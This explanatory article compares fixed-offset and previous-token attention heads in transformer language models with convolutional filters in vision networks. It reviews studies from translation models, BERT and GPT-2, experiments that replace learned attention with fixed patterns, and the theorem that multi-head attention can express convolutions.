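# Previous-token and fixed-offset attention heads as local filters in language models

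## Background: convolutional filters in vision circuits and attention heads in language models

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and predict the next token. Information moves between token positions only through components called attention heads. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. In many heads, the weights depend on content, so the position of a pronoun might draw on an earlier name. Other heads, called fixed-offset heads, put much of their weight on the token a fixed number of positions back, on almost any text. This number is the head's offset. It is most often 1, and a head with offset 1 is called a previous-token head.

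Image-recognition networks contain convolutional filters, which read at fixed offsets by design. Researchers who studied one such network in 2020 and 2021 showed in some detail how its filters combine small curves into larger ones and curves into circles. A fixed-offset head looks a lot like a filter with zero weights at most positions in its window, but the likeness could be superficial. A filter's offsets are built into the architecture, while a head's offset comes from the same matching mechanism that other heads use to find names and verbs. It is also unclear whether later parts of a language model use the head's output the way a circle detector uses curves.

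### Convolutions

Take a sequence of vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$, one for each position. A causal convolution with a window of three computes

$$y_t = W_0 x_t + W_1 x_{t-1} + W_2 x_{t-2}$$

at every position $t$. Each $W_d$ is a matrix whose entries the network learns in training, and $d$ is the offset at which it reads. The three matrices together are the kernel, or filter, and each single matrix is a tap. "Causal" means that the sum includes only the current position and earlier ones, which a model that predicts the next token needs. Filters for images have no such restriction and read in all directions around a point.

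This formula has three properties even before training. Its window is limited, so $x_{t-3}$ has no effect on $y_t$. It uses the same weights at every position, which means $W_1$ is the same matrix at the tenth token as at the thousandth. The weights also don't depend on the input. $W_1$ multiplies the previous vector in the same way whether that vector represents a comma or a surname.

The simplest interesting kernel has $W_1$ equal to the identity matrix and the other taps equal to zero. Then $y_t = x_{t-1}$, so the convolution shifts the whole sequence by one, which is roughly what an ideal previous-token head does. This kernel doesn't detect patterns across tokens, which requires at least two nonzero taps. Suppose one coordinate of each vector is 1 when the token is "New" and another is 1 when the token is "York". A kernel that adds the "York" coordinate at offset 0 to the "New" coordinate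 at offset 1 gives 2 at the end of "New York" and at most 1 everywhere else. Subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero (ReLU) makes the output positive only for "New York". The output for "York New" is zero because the kernel has separate weights for separate offsets.

For images the formula has two offsets, horizontal and vertical, and one matrix for each pair. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write the sharing of weights as an equation between connections. In a more compact notation than theirs, let $w_{ab}(p, q)$ be the weight that connects feature $a$ at place $p$ in one layer to feature $b$ at place $q$ in the next. Then, for every shift $s$,

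$$w_{ab}(p+s,\; q+s) = w_{ab}(p, q)$$

The weight depends only on where the two features lie relative to each other. Moving the image therefore moves the activations by the same amount, which is called translation equivariance (it holds only approximately if the network also shrinks the image between layers). A convolutional network needs to learn each small edge detector only once, while a network without this constraint on its weights learns the same detectors repeatedly at different places in the image when given a visual task.

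### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. An early layer, mixed3b, contains units that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, although nobody trained the network to find curves. Each of these curve detectors responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used them as a main example in arguing that people can read understandable algorithms from a network's weights.

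A curve detector gets most of its input from line detectors and from smaller, cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. *Zoom In* examines the connection from one early curve detector to one later detector of the same orientation. The layer performs a 5-by-5 convolution, so this connection is a grid of 25 weights, one for each offset. The positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. At each point along that curve, the early unit increases the later unit's activation if it detects a curve tangent to the path there. An early detector of the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same path, so it decreases the later unit's activation. For a detector of a curve rotated by 90 degrees, the grid of weights is also rotated by 90 degrees.

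A convolutional kernel is also a picture of the pattern that its unit detects. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array, with axes for relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input feature and output feature. Fixing one input feature and one output feature leaves a two-dimensional grid of weights, which can be displayed as an image. This image means little until researchers establish what the input and output units respond to, for instance by generating images that activate them strongly. They can then interpret a curved streak of positive weights as "small curves along a bigger curve".

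Weights in later layers can be read the same way. A unit in the later layer mixed4c detects cars, and its weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. A photograph with wheels above windows would match it poorly, even though all the parts are there. Curve detectors feed into units that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. At each step, a unit combines features that the previous layer detected at neighbouring positions, and the offsets determine their arrangement.

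These readings are quite trustworthy for curves. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence, including how units respond to artificial curves and to rotated images. Reconstruction is probably the most persuasive kind to a sceptic. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial network from scratch using the principles they had read off the weights, and its curve units approximate the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. A badly mistaken reading would be unlikely to produce such a result.

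The 5-by-5 grids are partly a simplification. InceptionV1 applies a 1-by-1 convolution that reduces many features to a few, then a ReLU, then the 5-by-5 convolution. The published pictures show the product of the two sets of weights, ignoring the ReLU between them. Voss and colleagues give a case where this kind of shortcut misleads. Units that detect object boundaries respond to a change between fine texture and smooth surface in either direction. Multiplying the weights over two layers makes the two directions cancel, so fine texture seems irrelevant to these units even though they depend on it.

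Some units also respond to several unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A kernel that connects two such units doesn't depict any single pattern. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activity as a sum of a few active features, to the early layers. This split some of the mixed units into cleaner parts and revealed additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the known family. The 2020 inventory of curve units was therefore incomplete, but the additions broadly fit the original account.

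### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector, and every layer of the network adds something to the vector at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another. Attention layers, each made up of several heads in parallel, carry information between positions. The layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), work on each position separately.

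The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Different heads can therefore write to different parts of the stream without interfering with each other. As a result, the vector at a given position may also contain information about neighbouring tokens, which earlier layers have stored in some of its dimensions. This is important for fixed-offset heads.

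A head does its work in a few steps. From the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at each position it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. For a current position $i$ and a source position $j$, the match between query and key gives the attention logit

$$\ell_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where $c$ is the number of coordinates in a query. A causal mask removes every source that comes after the current position. The softmax function then turns the remaining logits into attention weights,

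$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{\ell_{i,j}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{\ell_{i,n}}}$$

which are never negative and always sum to 1 at each position. Finally the head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is the head's value-output matrix.

Elhage and colleagues point out that this last formula splits into two independent parts. The query and key matrices determine the table of weights $A$, and so where the head reads. The value-output matrix determines what the head copies from there and in what form it arrives. They suggest imagining that we run a model made only of attention layers once, record all the attention weights, and then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens (leaving aside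 a rescaling step called layer normalization), because the weighting depended on content only through the attention pattern, which is now fixed.

Many heads rely heavily on that dependence. In one-layer models, the same researchers found heads that partly specialise in words that the tokenizer has split. The tokenizer may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". At the fragment "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph", wherever it is in the text, and raises the probability of "alph". A convolution with a window of three could do this only if the earlier name were at most two tokens back.

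*Translution* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the basic trade-off between convolution and attention. A convolution uses everything in its window, including irrelevant pixels near the edge of an object, while attention can select what is relevant at any distance. But a convolution has a separate matrix for each direction and distance, while attention uses the same query, key and value matrices everywhere. The paper adds that the convolutional window can be described as a special case of attention, with a score of 1 inside the window and 0 outside. That is right about the window, but it leaves out the separate matrices, which made the curve detector's kernel readable.

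The two formulas come close together when a head's attention weights depend only on the offset. Write $a_d$ for the weight at offset $d$ and $W$ for the value-output matrix. The head then computes

$$h_t = a_0 W x_t + a_1 W x_{t-1} + a_2 W x_{t-2} + \dots$$

which is a convolution whose taps are all multiples of one matrix. For an ideal previous-token head, $a_1$ is 1 and the rest are 0, so the head delivers $W x_{t-1}$ and nothing else. But the residual stream still holds $x_t$, and after the addition it holds $x_t + W x_{t-1}$. That is a kernel with two different taps. A following MLP can apply a threshold to the sum, much as in the "New York" example, so a head that merely shifts information could still be half of a pattern detector.

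A convolution gives exactly zero weight to everything outside its window, but an attention head can only approximate this because a softmax over finite logits gives every visible token some weight. Suppose 100 tokens are visible and all but the previous one have a logit of 0. To put 90% of its weight on the previous token, the head needs a logit there of about 6.8. With 1,000 visible tokens, it needs about 9.1. A fixed-offset head has to keep a margin of that size over every competing token, including those whose content matches the query well.

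### Where position comes from

The attention logit depends on positions $i$ and $j$ only through the vectors at those positions. If the vectors encode only the content of the tokens, reordering the tokens doesn't change the logit between any given pair. Without a causal mask, the outputs are reordered in the same way but otherwise unchanged, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same three vectors in a different order. Fan and colleagues mean this when they write that the transformer "has no built-in notion of order". A causal mask partly breaks the symmetry, because the first token can attend only to itself while the tenth can attend to ten tokens.

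Transformer designers have three main ways to supply the missing position information. They can add a vector for each token's absolute position to that token's vector before the first layer. They can add a number to each attention logit that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Or they can use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that their dot product depends on relative position.

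Added position vectors are hard to compare with convolution because they encode absolute position and mix it with content, and a model that uses them can fail when the content moves. Fan and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens, on handwritten digits at the centre of an 84-by-84-pixel frame. It classified 98.48% of centred test digits correctly, but only 18.18% of digits placed at random in the frame, where guessing would get about 10%. A model trained on randomly placed digits reached 92.64% on such digits, so the task itself was learnable. The position vectors are probably not the only cause of the failure, since the patches are 12 pixels wide and moving a digit by five pixels also changes how the grid cuts it up. Still, the model had clearly not learned a rule about relative position that carried over to the rest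 of the frame.

Heads can nevertheless recover relative position from absolute vectors. Elhage and colleagues sketch how, assuming the position vectors consist of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, whether designed or learned. Shifting such a vector by a fixed number of positions rotates it. The query and key matrices can include a rotation that cancels the one for a chosen offset, so that the match is best at that offset anywhere in the text. Their own one-layer models used position vectors that enter the queries and keys, and these models tended to develop a few heads that attend strongly to certain relative positions. The head they show attends to either the previous token or the current one.

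### Three tests

The claim that an attention head "behaves like a convolutional filter" is too vague to check. It combines three narrower claims, and a head can satisfy some of them without satisfying the others.

One requirement for a head to act as a convolutional filter is that its attention weights depend only on relative position. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the previous token at position 20, it should put about 80% there at position 900 as well. Researchers can check this by comparing the weight at a given offset across positions, or by moving the same passage further into a long text. A convolution meets this requirement automatically because it applies the same kernel at every position. A head with added position vectors might hold its offset over part of the context and lose it elsewhere. Even a good previous-token head must behave differently at the first token, which has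 no predecessor.

The next claim is that the head ignores content, so its attention pattern should not change when the tokens are replaced with others, even random ones. Averages can be misleading here. A head that gives the previous token 60% of its weight on average might do so on every text, or it might give that token all its weight at six positions out of ten and none at the other four, depending on the words. Only the first behavior resembles a kernel. The one-layer head that attends to "the previous token or the present one" raises the same problem, because it could split its attention between the two offsets in a fixed ratio or switch between them depending on the tokens.

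The last claim is that the head's output helps form a larger feature out of neighbouring ones, as small curves along a path form a larger curve in InceptionV1. The curve kernels there were interesting because of what they helped to build, and a head could keep a perfect offset on every text without helping to build anything similar. This claim is the hardest of the three to establish, because any later layer can read from the residual stream and the attention pattern doesn't show which ones do. There is at least one well-known case of use in a broader sense, the induction circuit described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). In this circuit, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, and a later head uses it to continue a repeated sequence.

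## 2017–2020: heads that attend to the neighbouring word, and their replacement by fixed patterns

Much of the early evidence on fixed-offset heads comes from machine translation, where a convolutional network briefly held the record in 2017. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, built this system from two stacks of convolutional layers, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. Most kernels have a width of 3, and each additional layer of that width extends the context by two tokens. The decoder of the English–French system has twelve such layers, so each prediction can depend on only the last 25 tokens of the translation so far.

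The system did well despite this narrow window. Translation researchers usually report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with the number of short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. On a standard English–German test, the convolutional system scored 25.16, and Google's recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, scored 24.61. For English–French, the scores were 40.51 and 38.95. A wider window at each layer didn't necessarily help. In a smaller version of the system, a 13-layer encoder scored 21.63 with kernels of width 3 and 21.09 with kernels of width 7.

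Gehring and colleagues also added absolute position vectors to the input, but leaving them out lowered the score by only 0.5 BLEU. The kernels' separate taps already distinguish the previous word from the next.

Every decoder layer of the system also had an attention mechanism that determined which source words to draw on, so the kernels handled context within each language and attention linked the two languages. A month later, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the convolutions and used attention for both. Its transformer scored 28.4 on English–German and 41.8 on English–French. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) presents self-attention, or attention within a single sequence, as a remedy for the convolutional system's limited context, since each position can use information from every other position in one layer. Some heads still learned to attend to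 nearby words, although the new architecture did not require it.

### Neighbour-attending heads in translation models and BERT

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) examined transformers that translate English into Russian, German and French. The encoder has six layers of eight heads. It reads the whole source sentence at once, so its heads can attend to the next token as well as the previous one. The paper calls a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. For every positional head found, this position was either the previous or the next token.

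The largest attention weight of every positional head also averaged more than 0.8. The two figures together mean that such a head gives its preferred neighbour at least 70% of its attention on average, because the exceptions can contribute at most 0.1 to the 0.8. The head is therefore quite close to a single-tap kernel, at least on ordinary sentences.

To find out which heads the translations depended on, Voita and colleagues attached a gate to each encoder head and continued training with a penalty on every open gate, which closed the gates of the heads the model needed least. With 10 of the 48 encoder heads left, the English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU. A model for film subtitles lost 0.25 with four heads left. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had every type that the researchers had identified: positional heads, heads that follow a grammatical relation such as verb to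 object, and a head that attends to the rarest words in the sentence. After further pruning, some positional heads also began to follow grammatical relations, which a convolutional tap couldn't do.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found similar heads in BERT, a model that reads in both directions and learns by filling in masked words. They ran the base version, which has 144 heads in 12 layers, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and averaged the attention weights. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half of their attention to the previous token. Five gave more than half to the next token, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6.

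These averages could obscure heads whose behavior changes from word to word, as it does in other BERT heads. One such head links direct objects to their verbs, but on words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to a separator token at the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to this token as a way of doing nothing when their function doesn't apply.

Grammatically related words in English often stand next to each other. One BERT head connects a modifying noun to the noun it modifies with 70.4% accuracy, but always guessing the next word gives 70.2%, so it would be hard to tell from this relation alone whether the head follows grammar or position. For determiners such as "the", the best head finds the right noun 94.3% of the time and the best fixed offset only 51.7%, so that head must be using content.

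Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured more directly how much attention depends on content. They studied GPT-2 small, a decoder-only model that predicts the next token, like most current language models. For every head, they compared the attention weights on individual sentences with the average weights at the same positions. The variability score is near 0 if the pattern is the same on every sentence and can rise to 1. Head 11 in layer 4 (counting from zero), which attends to the previous token, scored 0.004, the lowest of all 144 heads.

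The same head also had the highest share of attention between grammatically related words, 42%. The previous token in these sentences had a 42% chance of being related to the current one anyway, so this isn't a sign of grammatical knowledge. The variability score covers only the first ten tokens of each sentence, and all the sentences came from Wikipedia, so it can't show that the pattern would hold for random tokens or far into a long text. Still, it is the best early evidence that a head in a language model can ignore content almost completely.

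### Fixed patterns in place of learned heads

A model shouldn't need to learn queries and keys for a head that always reads the previous token. There was already reason to think translation models could work with less flexible components. *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (2019) reports that convolutions with a fixed window and the same weights at every position can compete with self-attention.

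In 2020, two groups replaced attention weights in transformers with fixed numbers before training, while the model still learned what each head copies. A fixed head that puts all its weight on the previous token is strictly a convolutional tap. Several such heads with different offsets approximate a full convolution, and mathematical work from 2019 onwards made this relation exact.

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) replaced seven of the eight learned attention heads in each encoder layer with fixed patterns. Three of these heads attend only to the current, previous or next token. The other four spread their attention over longer stretches of the sentence to the left or right. Trained on 2.9 million German–English sentence pairs, an ordinary transformer scored 25.02 BLEU into German and 30.99 into English.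 The model with fixed heads scored 24.63 and 30.61, and neither difference was statistically significant. A model with one learned head per encoder layer and no fixed heads scored lower (23.87 and 30.17), so the fixed heads were useful. Fixing the eighth head as well barely changed the scores.

The fixed patterns helped most when training data was scarce. With 133,000 Vietnamese–English sentence pairs, they raised the score for translation into English from 26.15 to 29.16. An ordinary transformer has to learn that neighbouring words matter, and a small dataset may not contain enough examples for that. With 11.5 million German–English pairs, the advantage disappeared, and the fixed heads scored slightly lower from German into English (33.50 against 34.10).

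Raganato and colleagues then disabled one pattern at a time in the trained models. Disabling the previous-word heads lowered the scores of the two German–English models by 3.05 and 3.26 BLEU, more than disabling any other pattern. Disabling the next-word heads lowered them by 2.08 and 1.36, and disabling the learned heads reduced them by less than one point. Disabling the current-word heads made almost no difference, probably because the residual stream already carries the current word forward. These losses may overstate how much a model needs each pattern, because the models were not retrained without it. But they show that later layers used the previous-word heads' output.

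*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) uses fixed patterns for all self-attention, in the decoder as well as the encoder. Each head has a bell-shaped pattern, with a weight of about 0.40 on the central token, 0.24 on each neighbour and 0.05 on each token one step further out. The centre is the previous or next token in the encoder, and the previous or current token in the decoder. The table gives some of the paper's BLEU scores. Cross-attention is the decoder's attention to the encoder's output.

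| Translation task | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | Self- and cross-attention fixed | Self-attention fixed, one learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small dataset | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English–Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English–German, large dataset | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
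| English–French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Replacing learned self-attention with fixed windows never lowered the score by more than 1.2 BLEU. Self-attention did contribute to translation quality, since the English–Romanian score dropped from 33.0 to 27.0 when You and colleagues removed it. Fixed windows recovered nearly all of that loss. The choice of offsets also mattered. When they centred every head in the lowest and highest layers on the previous token, the small English–German model scored 27.4, compared with 30.3 for the best mixture of offsets.

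They also cut the bell curve down to three tokens, which turns each head into a convolution of width 3, and the small English–German model still scored 30.1. In the narrowest version, each head attends to exactly one token with a weight of 1, like the shift kernel $y_t = x_{t-1}$, and the model scored 29.8. Its encoder has five layers, each of which reads one token to either side, so a vector at the top can depend on at most 11 tokens, while the source sentences average about 28. This encoder was still nearly as good as one that could attend to the whole sentence.

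There is some evidence that these models combine neighbouring tokens into larger features. You et al. suspected that the MLPs were compensating for the inflexibility of fixed attention, and compared four-layer models with and without MLPs. Removing the MLPs lowered BLEU by 1.8 points with learned attention and 3.2 with fixed attention. This is consistent with heads retrieving information from neighbouring tokens and MLPs detecting combinations, as in the "New York" example. But the experiment doesn't identify any combination that an MLP detects, so it is much weaker evidence than there is for curve detectors in InceptionV1.

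### Where fixed patterns fail

Replacing the cross-attention heads with fixed patterns, however, lowered scores by roughly 5 to 10 BLEU. You and colleagues used the average ratio of source length to target length to estimate where in the source sentence the decoder should be reading, and centred the heads there. Scores probably fell because languages order words differently, so the source word the decoder needs next may be far from the estimated position. English–Japanese lost about half its score and English–French about an eighth, which fits the difference in word order, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

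A single learned cross-attention head in the last decoder layer recovered most of the lost performance on most tasks, even when all self-attention was fixed. This fits a pruning result from a year earlier. When Voita and colleagues let their method prune any type of head, it removed encoder self-attention heads first, and cross-attention heads appeared to be the most important. In 2017, Gehring and colleagues had similarly used convolutions within each language and attention between them.

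Fixed self-attention also caused smaller losses in accuracy that the overall scores only partly reflect. On a German test of whether the verb agrees with its subject, fixing the attention lowered the accuracy of You and colleagues' model from 87.5% to 85.8%, and the gap grew with the distance between the two words. Raganato and colleagues tested ambiguous German words whose English translation depends on the context. Their model with seven fixed heads and one learned head was correct 83.4% of the time on one test set, slightly more often than the fully learned model. Disabling the learned head reduced this to 81.6%, and the loss was larger in a model with only one decoder layer. The meaning of an ambiguous word can depend on context anywhere in the sentence, but a head with a fixed offset always attends to the same relative position.

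### From translation models to language models

These early experiments used small models, all of which except GPT-2 had encoders that read in both directions. Most current language models lack such encoders.

Even for the translation models, equal scores don't prove that the learned heads had been static filters. If researchers froze a head in a finished model and nothing changed, that would be good evidence that the head had acted as one there, but Raganato and You trained new models in which every other component could adapt to the fixed patterns from the start. Some of the learned heads that Voita and colleagues found clearly depend on content, and the fixed models did about as well with few or no such heads in the encoder. The conclusion that a learned head was close to a filter is safe only for positional heads, where it rests mainly on the measured attention weights.

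Results for translation also can't be assumed to hold for a decoder-only model, which has no cross-attention. Its self-attention has to draw on both neighbouring tokens and relevant words far back in the text. Fixing every head to a few nearby offsets would leave the model unable to find and use those distant words.

Replacing only part of the attention is more promising. In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) replaced just the first self-attention layer of a language model with a layer that joins the vectors of words in a fixed local window. This slightly lowered perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on three datasets. Several newer language models keep attention and add short convolutions.

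More recently, in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) froze heads in decoder-only models during training. They trained a model with 124 million parameters halfway, replaced the attention weights of a quarter of its heads with fixed averages, and resumed training. The final perplexity was 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the increase was 0.51%.

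But most of these heads probably weren't previous-token heads. Li and colleagues selected the heads whose attention patterns varied least between texts, using a measure that favours heads with widely spread attention. The selected heads gave only 19.0% of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 40.7% for unselected heads after matching for layer. When the researchers froze up to a quarter of the heads, even patterns built from random positional preferences did almost as well as the averaged patterns. A small loss after freezing therefore mainly shows that the rest of the model can adapt, and is weak evidence about whether the original heads worked as local filters.

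## 2019–2021: when a set of heads equals a convolution, and where the two differ

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that one attention layer with $N$ heads can compute any convolution with $N$ taps, if it has a suitable encoding of relative position and each head has at least as many dimensions as the convolution has output channels. They stated the theorem for images, where nine heads suffice for a 3-by-3 kernel. It extends directly to sequences, where three heads suffice for a kernel of width 3.

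### One head for each offset

The proof constructs the layer explicitly. Each head attends only to the token at its assigned offset, and its value-output matrix serves as the convolution's weight matrix for that offset.

To make the heads ignore content, Cordonnier and colleagues set the query and key matrices that act on content to zero. The attention logit is then a dot product of two vectors. One of them, $r_d$, describes the offset $d$ between the current position and the source position. The other, $v$, belongs to the head. For text, a head that should attend to offset $D$ can use

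$$r_d = (d^2,\; d), \qquad v = (-\alpha,\; 2\alpha D)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. Their product is

$$v \cdot r_d = -\alpha d^2 + 2\alpha D d = -\alpha (d - D)^2 + \alpha D^2$$

The last term is the same for every source position, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining logit peaks at offset $D$ and falls off on both sides, faster for larger $\alpha$.

In a previous-token head with $D = 1$ and $\alpha = 5$, the logits of the current token and the token two back are 5 below the peak, and the logit of the token three back is 20 below it. The previous token therefore gets 98.7% of the attention. More distant tokens have such low logits that they hardly count, so an $\alpha$ of about 2.9 gives the previous token 90% of the attention in a text of any length. If all competing tokens had the same logit, the head would need a larger margin in a longer text.

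The weight reaches exactly 1 only as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Cordonnier and colleagues suggest that $\alpha = 46$ is enough with 32-bit numbers, and in practice it is, because $e^{-46}$ is about $10^{-20}$ and adding that to 1 changes nothing at this precision. Their reason, that the smallest positive 32-bit number is about $10^{-45}$, is slightly off, since the neighbours' weights would round to zero only at an $\alpha$ of about 104.

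With three such heads, for offsets 0, 1 and 2, the layer's output is

$$y_t = M_0 x_t + M_1 x_{t-1} + M_2 x_{t-2}$$

where $M_D$ is the value-output matrix of the head with offset $D$. Setting each $M_D$ equal to the tap $W_D$ of a given convolution makes the two layers identical, except at the first two positions.

### An example with three heads

Suppose the residual stream has a separate coordinate for each of the tokens "New", "York" and "City", and each coordinate is 1 for its token. Three heads write to the same unused coordinate. The head with offset 2 copies the "New" coordinate into it, the head with offset 1 copies "York", and the head with offset 0 copies "City". The table gives their contributions at the last of three tokens.

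| Last three tokens | Offset 2 ("New") | Offset 1 ("York") | Offset 0 ("City") | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| old York City | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New York mayor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| New Mexico City | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| City York New | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An MLP that subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero responds only to "New York City". The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are arranged the same way on a larger scale, where each offset matches a particular feature.

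The theorem leaves out the residual stream, which already carries $x_t$ to the MLP. In a real transformer, the head with offset 0 is therefore unnecessary, and two heads are enough for this detector.

### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. For sequences, Cordonnier and colleagues did no experiments and claim only that self-attention "has the capacity" to convolve.

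The image experiments used models with six layers of nine heads each, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In one version, the heads used the quadratic formula and learned only their target offset and steepness. The offsets started out random, but by the end of training the heads in the fourth layer had spread out into a grid around the current pixel. Heads in the first two layers stayed close to the current pixel, while some in deeper layers attended further away. This model classified 93.8% of test images correctly, the same as ResNet18, a standard convolutional network.

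The heads in that version could not use content, so their positional patterns are unsurprising. A better test is the version that learned its own offset vectors and included a content term in the logits. Some heads in its second and third layers still attended to a single pixel at a constant offset. When the researchers chose a different current pixel, the pattern moved with it, which shows that these heads depend on relative position. The evidence that they ignore content is weaker, because it comes mostly from attention weights averaged over 100 images. Other heads clearly used content. This model's accuracy was also lower (87.1%), probably because it was harder to train.

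Another result suggests that these models didn't need complete convolutions. In a variant whose heads could learn elongated patterns, some heads attended to a very thin strip of pixels or evenly to the whole image. Cordonnier and colleagues removed 15 such heads out of 54, which left five of the six layers with too few heads to express an arbitrary 3-by-3 kernel. After more training, accuracy returned to 93.4%.

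Vision researchers soon used the construction in practice. *ConViT* (2021) initializes some attention layers as convolutions, and *Transformed CNNs* (2021) converts trained convolutional layers into attention layers. Both methods set the offsets by hand at the start, so neither is evidence about whether a language model would learn them on its own.

### The number and size of heads

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, showed that the number of heads in the theorem is also the minimum. A layer with fewer heads than a kernel has taps can't compute some convolutions of that kernel size, assuming the input vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are taps.

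For a single output coordinate, the kernel is a grid of numbers with one row per offset and one column per input coordinate. A head uses the same value-output matrix at every offset, so every row of its grid is a multiple of the same row. The sum of two heads' grids therefore has at most two linearly independent rows. The kernel for "New York City" has three, because each offset reads a different coordinate, so it requires three heads, or two heads plus the residual stream.

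The heads don't have to be sharp, however. In an appendix, Cordonnier and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem, in which it is enough that weighted combinations of the heads' attention patterns, including negative weights, can isolate each offset. Suppose one head gives 70% of its attention to the current token and 30% to the previous one, and a second head does the reverse. With value-output matrices $A$ and $B$, the two taps are

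$$W_0 = 0.7A + 0.3B, \qquad W_1 = 0.3A + 0.7B$$

Any pair of taps is possible, with $A = 1.75\,W_0 - 0.75\,W_1$ and $B = 1.75\,W_1 - 0.75\,W_0$, but neither matrix is now a tap. $A$ is not the model's rule for the current token, because it also contains a negative multiple of $W_1$, which the second head's output cancels at that offset. Researchers can read taps directly from single heads only if the heads are sharp.

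The size of a head limits the rank of its tap, which is the number of independent directions in the tap's output. In GPT-2 small, a head's value matrix reduces each residual-stream vector from 768 coordinates to 64, and its output matrix expands the result back to 768, so the combined value-output matrix has rank at most 64. A tap in an ordinary convolution of this width can have rank 768. A single previous-token head can therefore pass on at most 64 independent directions of the previous token's vector, a twelfth of the total.

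The theorem deals with this by limiting the number of outputs. Heads of size 64 can compute any convolution that has 64 output coordinates. To match convolutions with more outputs exactly, Cordonnier and colleagues recommend making each head as large as the layer's output, and their own models used heads of size 400. In GPT-2 small, all twelve heads of a layer would have to share one offset to produce one full-rank tap. With four heads at each of three offsets, the layer could compute a convolution of width 3 with taps of rank 256.

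A language model may not need taps of such high rank. Each tap in the "New York City" detector has rank 1. Convolutions in vision networks are often limited in rank too. For example, InceptionV1 compresses many features into a few before it applies a 5-by-5 kernel. The rank limit therefore distinguishes heads from textbook convolutions, but not from the filters that researchers have studied.

### One matrix and no negative weights

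A single head that spreads its attention over several offsets is much more restricted than a convolution of the same width. Its taps are $a_0 W$, $a_1 W$, $a_2 W$ and so on, all multiples of one matrix.

As a result, such a head is poor at recognising order. Suppose it gives half its attention to the current token and half to the previous one, and its matrix adds up the "New" and "York" coordinates. The output is then 1 at the end of both "New York" and "York New". Unequal weights don't fix this. With 70% on the current token and 30% on the previous one, the matrix can give "York" more weight than "New" so that "New York" scores higher than "York New", but then "York York" scores higher still. A convolution can tell all three apart because it can match "New" only at the previous token and "York" only at the current one.

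The softmax also never produces negative attention weights $a_d$, so a head can't compute the difference $x_t - x_{t-1}$. That would require $a_0 W = I$ and $a_1 W = -I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and so $a_1 = -a_0$. Differences between neighbours are basic to vision. An edge is where brightness changes, and the kernels of curve detectors have both positive and negative weights.

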